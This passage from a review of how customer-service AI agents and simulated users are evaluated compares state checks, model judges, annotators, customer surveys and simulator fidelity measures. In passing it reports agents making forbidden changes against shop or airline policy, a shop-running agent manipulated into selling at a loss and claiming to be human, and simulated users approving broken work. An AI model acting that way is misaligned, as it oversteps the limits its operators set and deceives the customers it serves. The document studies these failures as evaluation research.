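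The human labels aren't perfect either. Before settling their differences, the two annotators disagreed about task correctness in 16% of the runs, nearly as often as the state check disagreed with their final labels. They found it harder to judge whether the agent had followed the policy, and disagreed in 26% of runs even after clarifying the criterion and trying again. On that question, none of the automatic evaluators did better than a rule that always answered "compliant".

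### Forbidden changes

The last column of the table covers the most serious errors, in which an agent changed the database when it should have refused. In one run, an agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it, and the conversation ended politely. The state check failed the run, but the model judge passed it.

The annotators confirmed forbidden changes in 11 runs in their sample. In the main experiment, the GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. The simple rule flagged all 11, but this was to be expected because Im counted a run as a forbidden change only if a change had occurred in a task that called for none, which is what the rule checks for.

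A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The state check marked 40 of these runs as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy marked 34, the simple rule marked 24, and GPT-4.1 mini marked only 6. In most of the errors that the rule missed, the agent made a change the task called for, but at the wrong time or with the wrong content, such as a refund for the wrong item.

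The rule is still useful because a shop would only have to specify whether each kind of request should lead to a change. Cuadron and colleagues' results suggest why this fact is so informative. They compared agents' runs with successful ones and found that each extra or missing database change cut the odds of passing by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the tests. An extra or missing lookup had a much smaller effect, partly because a state check ignores lookups.

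The rule also repeats any mistake in the answer key. It would have failed Claude Opus 4.5 for the upgrade, because the key for that task called for no change.

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, caught every forbidden change, but it also marked 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct as failures. Without the policy, it marked 11 of them as failures. A stricter judge therefore isn't necessarily more accurate. The judges' accuracy depended on the model and the prompt, so these figures don't show how a newer model would perform.

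Im also tried having a model review each database change before the agent made it. This did not significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes, and the reviewer sometimes blocked legitimate ones. In one run, it rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation of the order's status. The tool's output included the status at character 950, but the reviewer received only the first 800 characters. Testers should check what a model judge received before blaming its judgement.

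Without the reviewer, in 19.3% of all airline runs, agents changed the database when the task called for no change. In the shop, where fewer tasks require a refusal, the figure was 0.8%. An airline that relied on the GPT-4.1 mini judge would have missed nearly all of these forbidden changes.

The state check also misses some policy violations. Im cites a study of the airline tests in which Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of database-changing calls broke the policy even though the final state matched the goal state.

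### What the customers thought

A customer's own opinion differs even more from the state check, though it seems the natural standard for customer service. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants reported in a survey after each of the 495 conversations whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the failed runs successful and 33% of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful.

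Participants were no more likely to report success when the agent had passed the state check (67%) than when it had failed (71%). These percentages imply that participants considered about 68% of all conversations successful, which is close to the state check's pass rate of 63.6%. The overall rates are similar even though the two verdicts differed in about 47% of conversations.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from correct refusals. Participants could answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. The state check passed 81% of the conversations with this answer. In those cases, the participant and the check probably agreed about what had happened, even though the participant did not get the refund or the new flight. The 33% appears to include these answers.

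There are several possible reasons why people judged so many failed runs successful:

- The customer can't see the company's records and may take a promised refund for a completed one. The participants' partial view of the agent's tool use gave them more evidence than a real customer would have, although they may not have understood it.
- A customer who gets something the policy forbids, such as the cancelled reservation in Im's example, has every reason to be pleased.
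- A participant who overlooked part of the script would not have noticed that it was missing from the result.
- The answer key may have been wrong. The study used the original τ-bench tasks, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that known faults may affect their exact figures.

The study doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Im's results offer a rough comparison, because those annotators could see both the policy and the database changes. They judged that the agent had handled the task correctly in about 24% of the runs that the state check marked as failures, far below the 70.6% that participants reported. Although the two studies used different agents and task versions, the gap suggests that faulty answer keys explain only part of the disagreement, and that much of it comes from what a customer knows and wants.

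Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to rate the service, including how efficient and human-like the agent was and whether they would use it again. The ratings had nearly the same distribution for passed and failed runs, so we can infer almost nothing from a pass about whether the customer found the service pleasant or efficient.

A model judge was not a good substitute for asking people. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it overstated how human-like the agent seemed by 1.11 points on a three-point scale. It also overstated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and the overall score by 18% of the scale's range, but it was slightly stricter than the participants on task completion.

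This last result is compatible with Im's finding that a model judge was far too lenient about completion, because the studies used different judges and compared them with different people. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with customers, who considered most failed runs successful. Im compared GPT-4.1 mini with reviewers who had read the policy and seen the database changes. A judge could be stricter than the customers and still pass many runs that such reviewers would fail.

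### Which question each verdict answers

The verdicts differ partly because they measure different things. The state check shows whether the records ended up as the test specified. The simple rule shows only whether the agent made a change when one was due and made none otherwise. A model judge without the goal state estimates whether the conversation and tool calls look like a success. Customers can say whether they believe they got what they wanted and how the service felt. Reviewers with the policy and the records can judge whether the agent should have acted as it did, although they may disagree with one another.

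The kettle refund, with its 30-day limit, shows how the answers can come apart:

| What happens | State check | Simple rule | Customer's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a refund after 45 days | Pass | Pass | Unsuccessful |
| The agent pays a refund after 45 days | Fail | Fail | Successful |
| The agent refunds the lamp instead of the kettle | Fail | Pass | Successful until the wrong amount arrives |
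| The agent promises a valid refund but never pays it | Fail | Fail | Successful until no money arrives |

The first row is a failure if the shop wants to know how many customers leave satisfied, even though the agent did its job. For checking whether the agent protects the shop's money, the second row is the bigger concern, and the customer is unlikely to report it.

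## Can simulated users predict decisions with real stakes?

A simulated customer scripted to seek a refund for her kettle keeps that goal throughout the conversation, however slow or irritating the agent is. A real owner might decide that the money isn't worth the trouble and leave. People who play customers on τ-bench also get their goals from a script, so neither kind of test can show how often someone with a free choice would lose interest, refuse or walk away.

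### Assigned goals and real ones

This concern is older than language-model simulators. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) defines real users as people who need what a system offers and have their own goal. Paid users earn their fee by finishing the dialogue, whatever its result, so they tend to drop a goal that would take longer to reach. In one example, a paid user asks a restaurant guide for Eritrean food. The system asks whether the user wants any kind of food, and the user says yes. In another, a real user objects and explains that Eritrean food resembles Ethiopian or Somali cooking. These examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often real users insist.

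Having a real goal can make people more persistent than role-players, or quicker to leave if they were never very interested. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied the second possibility. It introduces the term "decision fidelity" for how well simulated users reproduce the interest, hesitation and refusal of real people facing a real choice, which they can fail to do even when they sound human.

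### Sales conversations with known outcomes

Chen had access to 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 led to a verified payment. Chen cut those 793 off at the first payment because later messages about the service would have revealed the outcome.

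The main experiment used 374 conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers. A simulator based on Claude wrote the parent's next message at three points in each conversation, about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. It was given the real conversation up to that point and a profile of the family. A language model then classified the simulated message and the one the parent actually sent on the same five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4).

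The depth bias at one point is

D = depth of the simulated message − depth of the real message

A real parent who never paid wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting (depth 0). Given the same history, the simulator produced "How much?", which counts as considering (depth 3). The depth bias at that point is 3 − 0 = 3. If the simulator had matched this parent's depth at the other two points, the conversation's average depth bias would be (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1.

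Chen averaged the conversations in each group and subtracted one result from the other:

contrast = bias for non-buyers − bias for buyers = 0.396 − 0.092 = 0.304

Both messages follow the same history, so any labelling error that depends only on that history cancels out. The numerical scale treats all steps as equal, but the two groups also differed when Chen counted how often messages expressed resistance.

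| Simulator | Conversations | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 374 | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 200 | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | 200 | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

The first simulator made many reluctant parents sound interested, but it didn't invent purchases. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Messages classed as considering made up 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones, while those classed as deciding made up 4.3% of both.

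The average bias for buyers is small because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, which makes the imitation look more accurate than it was. The bias was +0.20 at the first point, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third. The simulated buyers were too keen early on and too hesitant shortly before the real ones paid.

### What a perfect simulator would score

Chen treats the contrast as a measure of failure and says a perfect simulator would score zero. This standard is too strict, because the simulator doesn't know who will eventually buy.

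Suppose 100 parents have had the same conversation so far, and half of them will pay. The future buyers' next messages average 3 on the scale, and the others' average 1. A simulator that reproduced this mix perfectly would average 2 for both groups. Its bias would be −1 for buyers and +1 for non-buyers, a contrast of 2, even though it matches the population as a whole.

A fairer measure is the average bias over all customers, which would be zero for a perfect simulator. The experiment used roughly equal numbers of buyers and non-buyers, but only 28% of customers in the full collection paid. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the full collection gives 0.28 × 0.092 + 0.72 × 0.396, or about +0.31. The simulator still overestimated how likely customers were to buy, so the study's basic finding holds.

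In the attempted fix, Chen told the simulator that real parents may be uninterested, stall or ignore a question, and that it shouldn't feign interest out of politeness. This improved the weighted average from +0.31 to about +0.02. The contrast hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers. But a perfect simulator without knowledge of the future would also show slightly too much interest among non-buyers and slightly too little among buyers.

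The instructed simulator could still make errors that an average hides, such as refusing at the wrong moments. A researcher could test this by measuring how well people predict, from the same history, whether a parent will pay. If people can tell which parents are about to leave, and the simulator's replies don't reflect the same signs, the remaining difference is at least partly a real failure of the simulator.

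### Replies to a sales pitch

The first simulator overstated parents' interest most after the agent made a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real parents' replies and 75.2% of simulated replies counted as "considering". After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who judged a sales agent by these simulated replies would overestimate the value of pitching.

Chen goes further and argues that the simulator rewards tactics that drive real customers away, but the figures don't support this for pitches. Real parents resisted a pitch (11.8% of replies) hardly more often than a neutral question (10.6%). They were also much more likely to consider buying after a pitch. The simulator exaggerated this interest, but that doesn't make pitching counterproductive. The study covers only the next reply, so it can't show whether a pitch made a purchase more likely.

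### The limits of one study

All the evidence comes from one company and one author. Parents in this setting negotiate for their children and often refuse indirectly, so the size of the bias may differ for someone seeking a refund. Outsiders cannot repeat the whole analysis because the company's raw conversations are private.

No people checked the labels. If the labelling model tended to label short messages as resistance, terse parents would seem more reluctant than they were, and this error wouldn't cancel out. Chen had a DeepSeek model relabel 150 conversations and found a similar contrast of 0.35. The contrast is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one model, although both models could mislabel short messages in the same way. With the DeepSeek labels, the bias for buyers was +0.20, about twice the original figure.

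The method examines single messages, and only at points where the real parent wrote one, so it never tests the moment when a customer stops replying, despite the paper's title. In a full simulated conversation, each overly interested reply could lead the agent to continue in a way it never did in the real one. Chen expects this to worsen the bias but didn't test it.

### Outcomes that come after the conversation

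A verified payment is stronger evidence than a role-player's report, but it still says little about what happens later. In each of these cases, the shop's database shows a correct refund for the kettle when the conversation ends:

| Outcome | What could happen next |
|---|---|
| Repeat contact | The customer writes again because she doesn't know when the money will arrive |
| Later regret | She learns that the guarantee would have given her a new kettle |
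| Understanding | She believes that she must also return the lamp |
| Health | She keeps using the leaking kettle and gets an electric shock |
| Harm to a third party | She gives the kettle to a neighbour without mentioning the leak |

A shop can record repeat contacts and link them to earlier conversations, but it will rarely learn about consequences that customers don't report. Simulated users can't fill this gap. If a tester asks a simulated user a week later whether it regrets its choice, it can produce a plausible answer, but it has no real consequences to draw on.

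In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were little better at recognising the right suggestions than if they had picked suggestions at random. A check that only searched the transcript for a correct condition would not show whether the participant had recognised it.

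Bad advice can also have consequences that don't appear in any transcript. Two participants playing a patient with bleeding around the brain described very similar symptoms. One was advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Live business measures can also miss the outcome that matters. *SimRPD* (2026) reports a one-week test of a recruitment agent with about 50,000 candidates. The share who gave their contact details rose from 3.8% to 4.4%, and conversations grew from 4.4 to 6.0 turns. The longer conversations might mean that candidates were more interested or just that they had to do more work, and neither figure measures whether anyone found a suitable job.

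### Simulated customers and a bank's real ones

Few studies have compared simulated and live results for the same agents. Even companies that use simulators in production may lack this evidence. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving deployed customer-service agents, acknowledges that its team has not yet measured how well the simulator matches live conversations.

The closest comparison in customer service comes from the Brazilian bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) examined four versions of an agent that helped customers with card deliveries. For each version, it compared 1,000 live conversations with 250 simulated ones. A model judge assessed both sets on the same five criteria, such as whether the agent checked the delivery data.

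The simulator, Snowglobe, correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and live scores was 0.74. This ranking is weak evidence because there were only four versions, and a random ranking would have at most one neighbouring pair swapped one time in six. A simpler simulator based on GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the version that was best in live use as the worst.

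Snowglobe was less useful for estimating absolute performance. Its failure score for the worst version was 55.6%, compared with 43.7% in live use. Its simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. They wrote 50 words or fewer in only 22.4% of conversations, compared with 89.0% for live customers.

Nubank then used simulation to choose which agents to try with real customers. Alcobaça and colleagues report two live A/B tests:

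| New agent | Change in cases completed without asking for a person | Change in net satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Broader card-management agent | +4.9 points | +36.7 points |
| The same agent with an open-weight model | +8.8 points | −1.2 points, within the margin of error |

The satisfaction score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of detractors. These results show that the bank's process, which included simulation, produced agents that did well with customers. They don't show how much the simulator contributed. The first test compared the new agent with its predecessor, which handled fewer kinds of request, rather than with a version developed without simulation.

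Before the second test, the team had screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. It never tried the rejected candidates live, so nobody knows whether some would have done better. Staff of Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, co-wrote the study.

### A mental-health chatbot

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) measured how often 14 versions of a chatbot made faulty replies to real and simulated users. They work mainly at Slingshot AI, which runs a mental-health chatbot called Ash. The correlation between the rates for real and simulated users was 0.82 for their best simulator, which they had trained on real conversations. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.63 for general-purpose models without this training.

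GPT-5 identified the faults in both sets of conversations. A person who checked its work on 100 real sessions agreed with only 45.2% of the faults it had flagged. The correlation therefore shows that simulation can predict how often GPT-5 will flag faults in a chatbot's replies, which is quite different from predicting whether users will benefit.

The same paper revisits an A/B test of a change that was meant to reduce faults in three chatbot models. The table gives the share of the chatbot's messages with a fault before and after the change:

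| Chatbot model | With simulated users | With real users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| C | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues say that all three models moved in the same direction in simulation and in live use, but their figures show that model C improved slightly with real users. The changes for B and C in live use were small enough to be due to chance. The simulation correctly predicted that the change would not reduce faults overall, but the predicted increase in faults was clear in live use for only one model.

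### Predicting clicks

Researchers have tested simulators against many more live experiments in marketing, where the decisions are simple and recorded automatically. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 past tests of advertising material at a large online retailer. For each test, it asked 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real participant, whether they would click.

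The simulator correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the click rate in 70% of tests, but always predicting a rise would have been right in 57%. The real effects were so small that an exact repeat of an experiment would find an effect in the same direction only about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% isn't clear evidence of predictive ability, partly because the simulator tended to predict rises and most of the real effects were positive.

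They also classified each result as launch, harmful or inconclusive. Simulated and real results fell into the same category in 41% of tests (standard error six points), compared with 33% by chance. The simulated effects were much larger than the real ones. Correcting the simulation with customers' earlier behaviour removed most of this error in the 16 tests where they tried it.

*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) reports that its agents predicted the right direction in 75% to 80% of cases across 40 tests. That figure, too, means little unless we know how often guessing the same direction every time would be right.

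The size of an effect seems harder for simulated users to predict than its direction. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight simulators with a live test of two ways of ranking products in a shopping app. All eight favoured the same ranking as the real shoppers, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the true value. The closest simulator, trained on real shopping sessions, estimated 0.71 times the true effect. GPT-6 Sol estimated 1.58 times and GPT-6 Luna 2.15 times.

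This was a single live test, and a shopper risks almost nothing by clicking. These results are therefore weak evidence about decisions to accept medical advice, pay for a service or give up on a refund.

### A simulated shop and a real one

AI agents have also run simulated and real shops. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent manages a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the test measures whether the agent can stay coherent over a long period, and its performance often deteriorates. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a later version covers a simulated year, and another has several agents compete. These tests capture some consequences that a short customer-service conversation leaves out, because a poor purchase can affect stock and cash much later.

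In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which also developed Vending-Bench 2, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Mischievous employees persuaded the agent to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be human. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop made a profit, but The Decoder reports that the agent could still be manipulated and made legal errors.

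Nobody ran the same agent with the same goods, prices and tools in both the simulation and the real shop, so the shop's losses neither confirm nor refute the simulated scores. The tungsten cubes do show that a test of long-term coherence can leave out customers who bargain for their own reasons and decide for themselves when to stop. But the employees weren't typical shoppers, so the shop's results are a poor guide to how the agent would do with the general public.

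## How can a simulator's fidelity be tested?

A shop could find out how far to trust its simulated customers by repeating every test with people, but then it would save nothing by simulating. Researchers have developed checks that take less work, which compare a simulator with a limited set of human conversations or with its own script. Many of these checks produce a single score, and a high score can mean different things.

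### Three levels of fidelity

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, distinguish three levels at which a simulator can be right or wrong. (They are a different team from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who ran the study with 451 participants.)

| Level | Question | A failure in the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Do simulated users rank agents as people do? | Simulated customers prefer the agent that real customers like less |
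| Population | Does a group of simulated users behave like a group of real ones? | Simulated customers hardly ever complain |
| Individual | Does each simulated user keep the goal, limits and manner of the real user it represents? | The kettle's owner accepts a gift card that the real owner refused |

A simulator can pass at one level and fail at another. Suppose half of the shop's customers want refunds and half want replacements. If the simulator swaps the two goals, the population still has the right mix, but every customer has the wrong goal. If the simulator makes all customers wordier and more polite, the population no longer matches the real one, but the better agent may still score higher. A simulated kettle owner can also keep her goal and her curt style but be lenient with one supplier's agent, which distorts the ranking of agents.

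Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give an example of this last problem from an ordinary simulation. A user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files, and another supplied only text prompts for generating them elsewhere. The same simulated user called both packages "perfect". A customer could plausibly give either reply, but together the replies hide the difference between the agents.

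### Agreement with people's ratings

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) mainly tested whether simulated users lead to the same ratings of AI assistants as real users do. They collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine assistants, 450 about mathematics problems and 459 about writing a document. Participants chose a problem or topic that interested them and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 afterwards.

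GPT-4o then played the users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. The researchers averaged these ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They compared the averages with people's ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

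| | Mathematics | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation without a user profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Words per message without a profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message with the best profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Words per message from people | 15.5 | 32.6 |

The profiles described traits such as how long a user's messages were and how the user gave feedback. A mathematics conversation simulated with a profile cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for one with a human.

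The improvement may not carry over fully to new users, because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator later imitated. If a participant kept objecting to a weak assistant, the profile could describe someone who objects a lot. The simulator would then reproduce the low rating partly because of the profile, rather than entirely because of the assistant's replies. The figures are also for the best of several kinds of profile, which the researchers chose using the same data.

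The document results are also weaker than they look. People gave most assistants similar ratings and rated only two lower, both from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, which account for six of the 27 groups. If people rated all six below the other 21, a simulator that separated the two sets but ordered the groups within each at random would still have an average correlation of about 0.52. The simulator without profiles scored close to that, at 0.55, so only the version with profiles offers much evidence of finer distinctions.

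*MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark of how humanlike simulated users seem, calls SimulatorArena's two types of task narrow. But SimulatorArena also shows that people often disagree with one another. Among pairs of participants who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% gave different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point. A simulator could therefore match one person's rating exactly and still not match another's.

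### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues introduced with their 451-person study, combines six components into a score from 0 to 100:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + C + E) / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely simulated users match people in communication style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, and reactions associated with errors. C is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. E measures how closely simulated ratings of the agent match people's survey answers.

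Each of the first four components is an average of several comparisons. For a behaviour with frequency m in the simulator and h in people, the similarity is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, so the similarity on this measure is 100 × 2 × 1 / (1 + 29), or about 6.7. Short messages are one of eight measures of style, and style is one of six components of the index, so a perfect match on this measure would raise the index by only about two points.

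| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 87.4 |
| Giving information (D2) | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (D3) | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 | 93.5 |
| Calibration (C) | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings (E) | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 92.7 |

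DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The last column compares separate groups of people with one another, so 92.7 is a more realistic target than 100.

A simulator with a higher index doesn't necessarily predict an agent's success rate better. GPT-5.1 scores above GPT-4o, although its calibration error is nearly twice as large (17.2 points against 9.6). Calibration makes up only a sixth of the index, so GPT-5.1's more human style and reactions outweigh its larger calibration error. A shop that mainly wants to predict success rates should look at C on its own.

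The similarity formula also depends only on the ratio between two frequencies. Rates of 1% and 3% score 50, and so do rates of 25% and 75%, even though the second difference would affect far more conversations. Because the index compares averages, a simulator that swapped goals between its customers could keep the same score.

### Checks against a script or a recorded session

Several other measures assess whether the simulated user did what it was supposed to do. For the "realism" score in *VISTA*, a model judge decides whether each message is consistent with the goal, profile and knowledge in the simulator's prompt, without comparing it to human conversations. In VISTA's shopping tests, the main simulator was consistent with its goal in 99.4% of cases, but two annotators gave its human-likeness an average of only 2.04 out of 3. VISTA also measures how varied the agent's tool calls are and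 how many distinct failures the conversations reveal. Both measures help developers find faults, but an implausible customer can reveal faults too.

*UserProxyBench* turns each script into several yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the user waited to be asked before giving a phone number. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulated user meets all of them. On the telecom tasks, the same agent passed 94.7% of runs with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the user, but Sonnet was faithful in only 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 73.7%.

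Across all tests, the simulated user broke its script in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs. The most common violation was front-loading, which had little effect on whether the agent passed. But in successful runs where it occurred, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so it passed an easier test. The violation rate measures whether the simulated user follows its script, which isn't the same as realism, since a real customer may well open with her name and phone number.

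*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge four aspects of the simulated user's conduct: consistency, following instructions, pursuing the goal, and format. It combines the four pass rates with a harmonic mean, which penalises a single weak result more than an ordinary average does. For example, pass rates of 90%, 90%, 90% and 30% have an ordinary average of 75% but a harmonic mean of 60%.

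They also argue against judging a simulator by how often the agent succeeds, because a simulated user can help the agent by revealing a constraint too early or inventing a detail. In one of their airline comparisons, their simulator scored higher for conduct than τ²-bench's (87.0 against 75.1), but the agent succeeded less often with it (42.4% against 47.2%).

The programming benchmark SWE-Together compares the simulated user with a recorded session. It measures how many of the original user's intentions reappear, whether the requests stay within the original task, and how often the user corrects the agent or shows frustration. According to Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, CUE, by Anjali Kantharuban and Jonas Mueller, instead assesses whether simulated users reproduce the patterns of success and failure in real interactions.

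### Ten deliberate defects

A developer needs to know which of the many available measures can detect a bad simulator. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by damaging a simulator on purpose. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Arena, a company that compares AI models.

Each simulation was based on a real session in which a person worked with an agent on an app, game, design or other product. A language model wrote a profile of the user, including their goal, firm requirements, manner and conditions for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a newly assigned agent, beginning with the real user's opening message and files, and could inspect the work as it developed.

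For each session and agent, the researchers ran a normal replay and a defective one, which differed only in one deliberate change to the simulator's set-up. For a measure that scores single conversations, the effect of a defect on pair i is

dᵢ = score of the normal replay − score of the defective replay

A measure detects the defect if the 95% confidence interval for the average of dᵢ lies entirely above zero. For measures that score whole populations, the researchers made 200 draws of 100 sessions each and counted the defect as detected if the defective population scored lower in at least about 97.5% of the draws. A suite (a collection of measures) detects a defect if any one of its measures does.

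The table shows the results for three earlier suites:

| Defect in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | No | No | No |
| Stays dissatisfied because of the original agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops early | No | No | Yes |
| States all requirements at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
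| Forgets firm requirements | No | No | Yes |
| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helps the agent debug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten, and the researchers' own suite detected all of them. However, the three suites in the table miss different things, and together they would have caught everything except favouritism.

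Some measures gave defective simulators better scores than normal ones. When the simulated users approved broken work, VISTA's best measure scored the defective population above the normal one in about 99% of comparisons. A developer who used that measure to select training conversations would have kept the wrong ones. SWE-Together's count of corrections also fell, which looked like an improvement, because a user who approves everything never corrects the agent. In the original benchmark, that count measures how much help an agent needed, so a low count was not meant as evidence of a good simulator.

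### How the new suite works

The new suite has measures at all three levels. To rank agents, a model judge labels the user's reactions and calculates a satisfaction score for each agent:

satisfaction = (acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labelled reactions

The suite then compares the resulting ranking with one based on real users.

This formula counts every stop as a good sign. A user who corrects the agent once and gives up scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. A user who makes two corrections, accepts the result and leaves also scores (1 + 1 − 2) / 4 = 0. The formula therefore can't reliably distinguish a user who gave up from one whose problem the agent eventually solved.

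At the population level, the suite compares real and simulated users on their mix of actions, their style, their response to errors, and the share of information they provide. To measure the overlap in actions, it takes the smaller of the two groups' shares for each action and adds these up. If 50% of real messages ask for changes, 30% report faults and 20% tell the agent to continue, and the simulated shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the overlap is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 out of 100.

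At the individual level, a model judge checks whether the simulated user kept the original user's goal, requirements and manner. In one replay, a simulated beginner who wanted a YouTube channel chose internet mysteries as its subject, whereas the real user had chosen alternate history. VISTA's and SWE-Together's measures gave the replay the top score for keeping the goal, but the model judge rated it a major departure. That rating is debatable, because the real user had asked the agent for ideas and picked one, so someone who received different suggestions might reasonably have chosen differently.

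### Why stopping early looked realistic

One defect cut each conversation to about half the length of the original session, so users had no chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections. The defect still raised the new suite's score for the mix of actions by an average of 18 points out of 100.

The reason is that the undamaged simulator already sent more messages than real users did, so stopping it early brought both the length of the conversations and the mix of actions closer to the human figures. Suppose real users send 10 messages on average and the simulator sends 25. The suite scores length by dividing the smaller number by the larger, which gives 40 out of 100. If the simulator stops after five messages, the score rises to 50, even though the simulated users now leave before the work is finished.

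None of the new suite's population measures detected that simulated users were stopping early. The suite was credited with detecting it because these users preserved fewer of the original requirements. On that measure, the normal replay beat the early-stopping one in only 56% of paired comparisons, counting ties as half. SWE-Together's measure of how many original intentions reappear detected the defect much better, because a user who leaves early never raises the later ones.

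### From average effects to single conversations

Detecting a defect across hundreds of replays is much easier than recognising it in one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues pooled the five defects that affect individual fidelity and tried to filter out the defective replays. With their best measure, a randomly chosen normal replay scored higher than a defective one 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A threshold strict enough to let through only 5% of the defective replays also rejected 90% of the normal ones.

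People found the task hard too. When they saw a normal and a defective replay side by side, they identified the defective one with 56% accuracy, counting "unsure" as half right. Accuracy was only 68% even for a defect that should have been obvious, where the simulated user switched language after the first message. This suggests that the comparison was confusing or that the raters were not reading closely, so their low accuracy is poor evidence that the defects were subtle.

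Favouritism shows the same contrast between small and large samples of bad behaviour. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Favouritism lowered tau by 0.04 on average, less than the drop of about 0.06 from reversing one of the 36 pairs that nine agents form.

When the researchers ranked the agents by SimulatorArena's ratings instead, favouritism lowered tau by 0.03, but the confidence interval just included zero. The new measure's advantage was clearer when favouritism affected half of the favoured agent's conversations. In that case, it scored the unbiased set higher 84% of the time, compared with 56% for the best measure from the earlier suites.

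### Six simulators on 351 real sessions

The researchers also used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 sessions with real users in 23 languages. Three of the simulators used the team's profiles with different models. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other three scores, so a low score at one level lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
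|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's profiles, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Team's profiles, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Team's profiles, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
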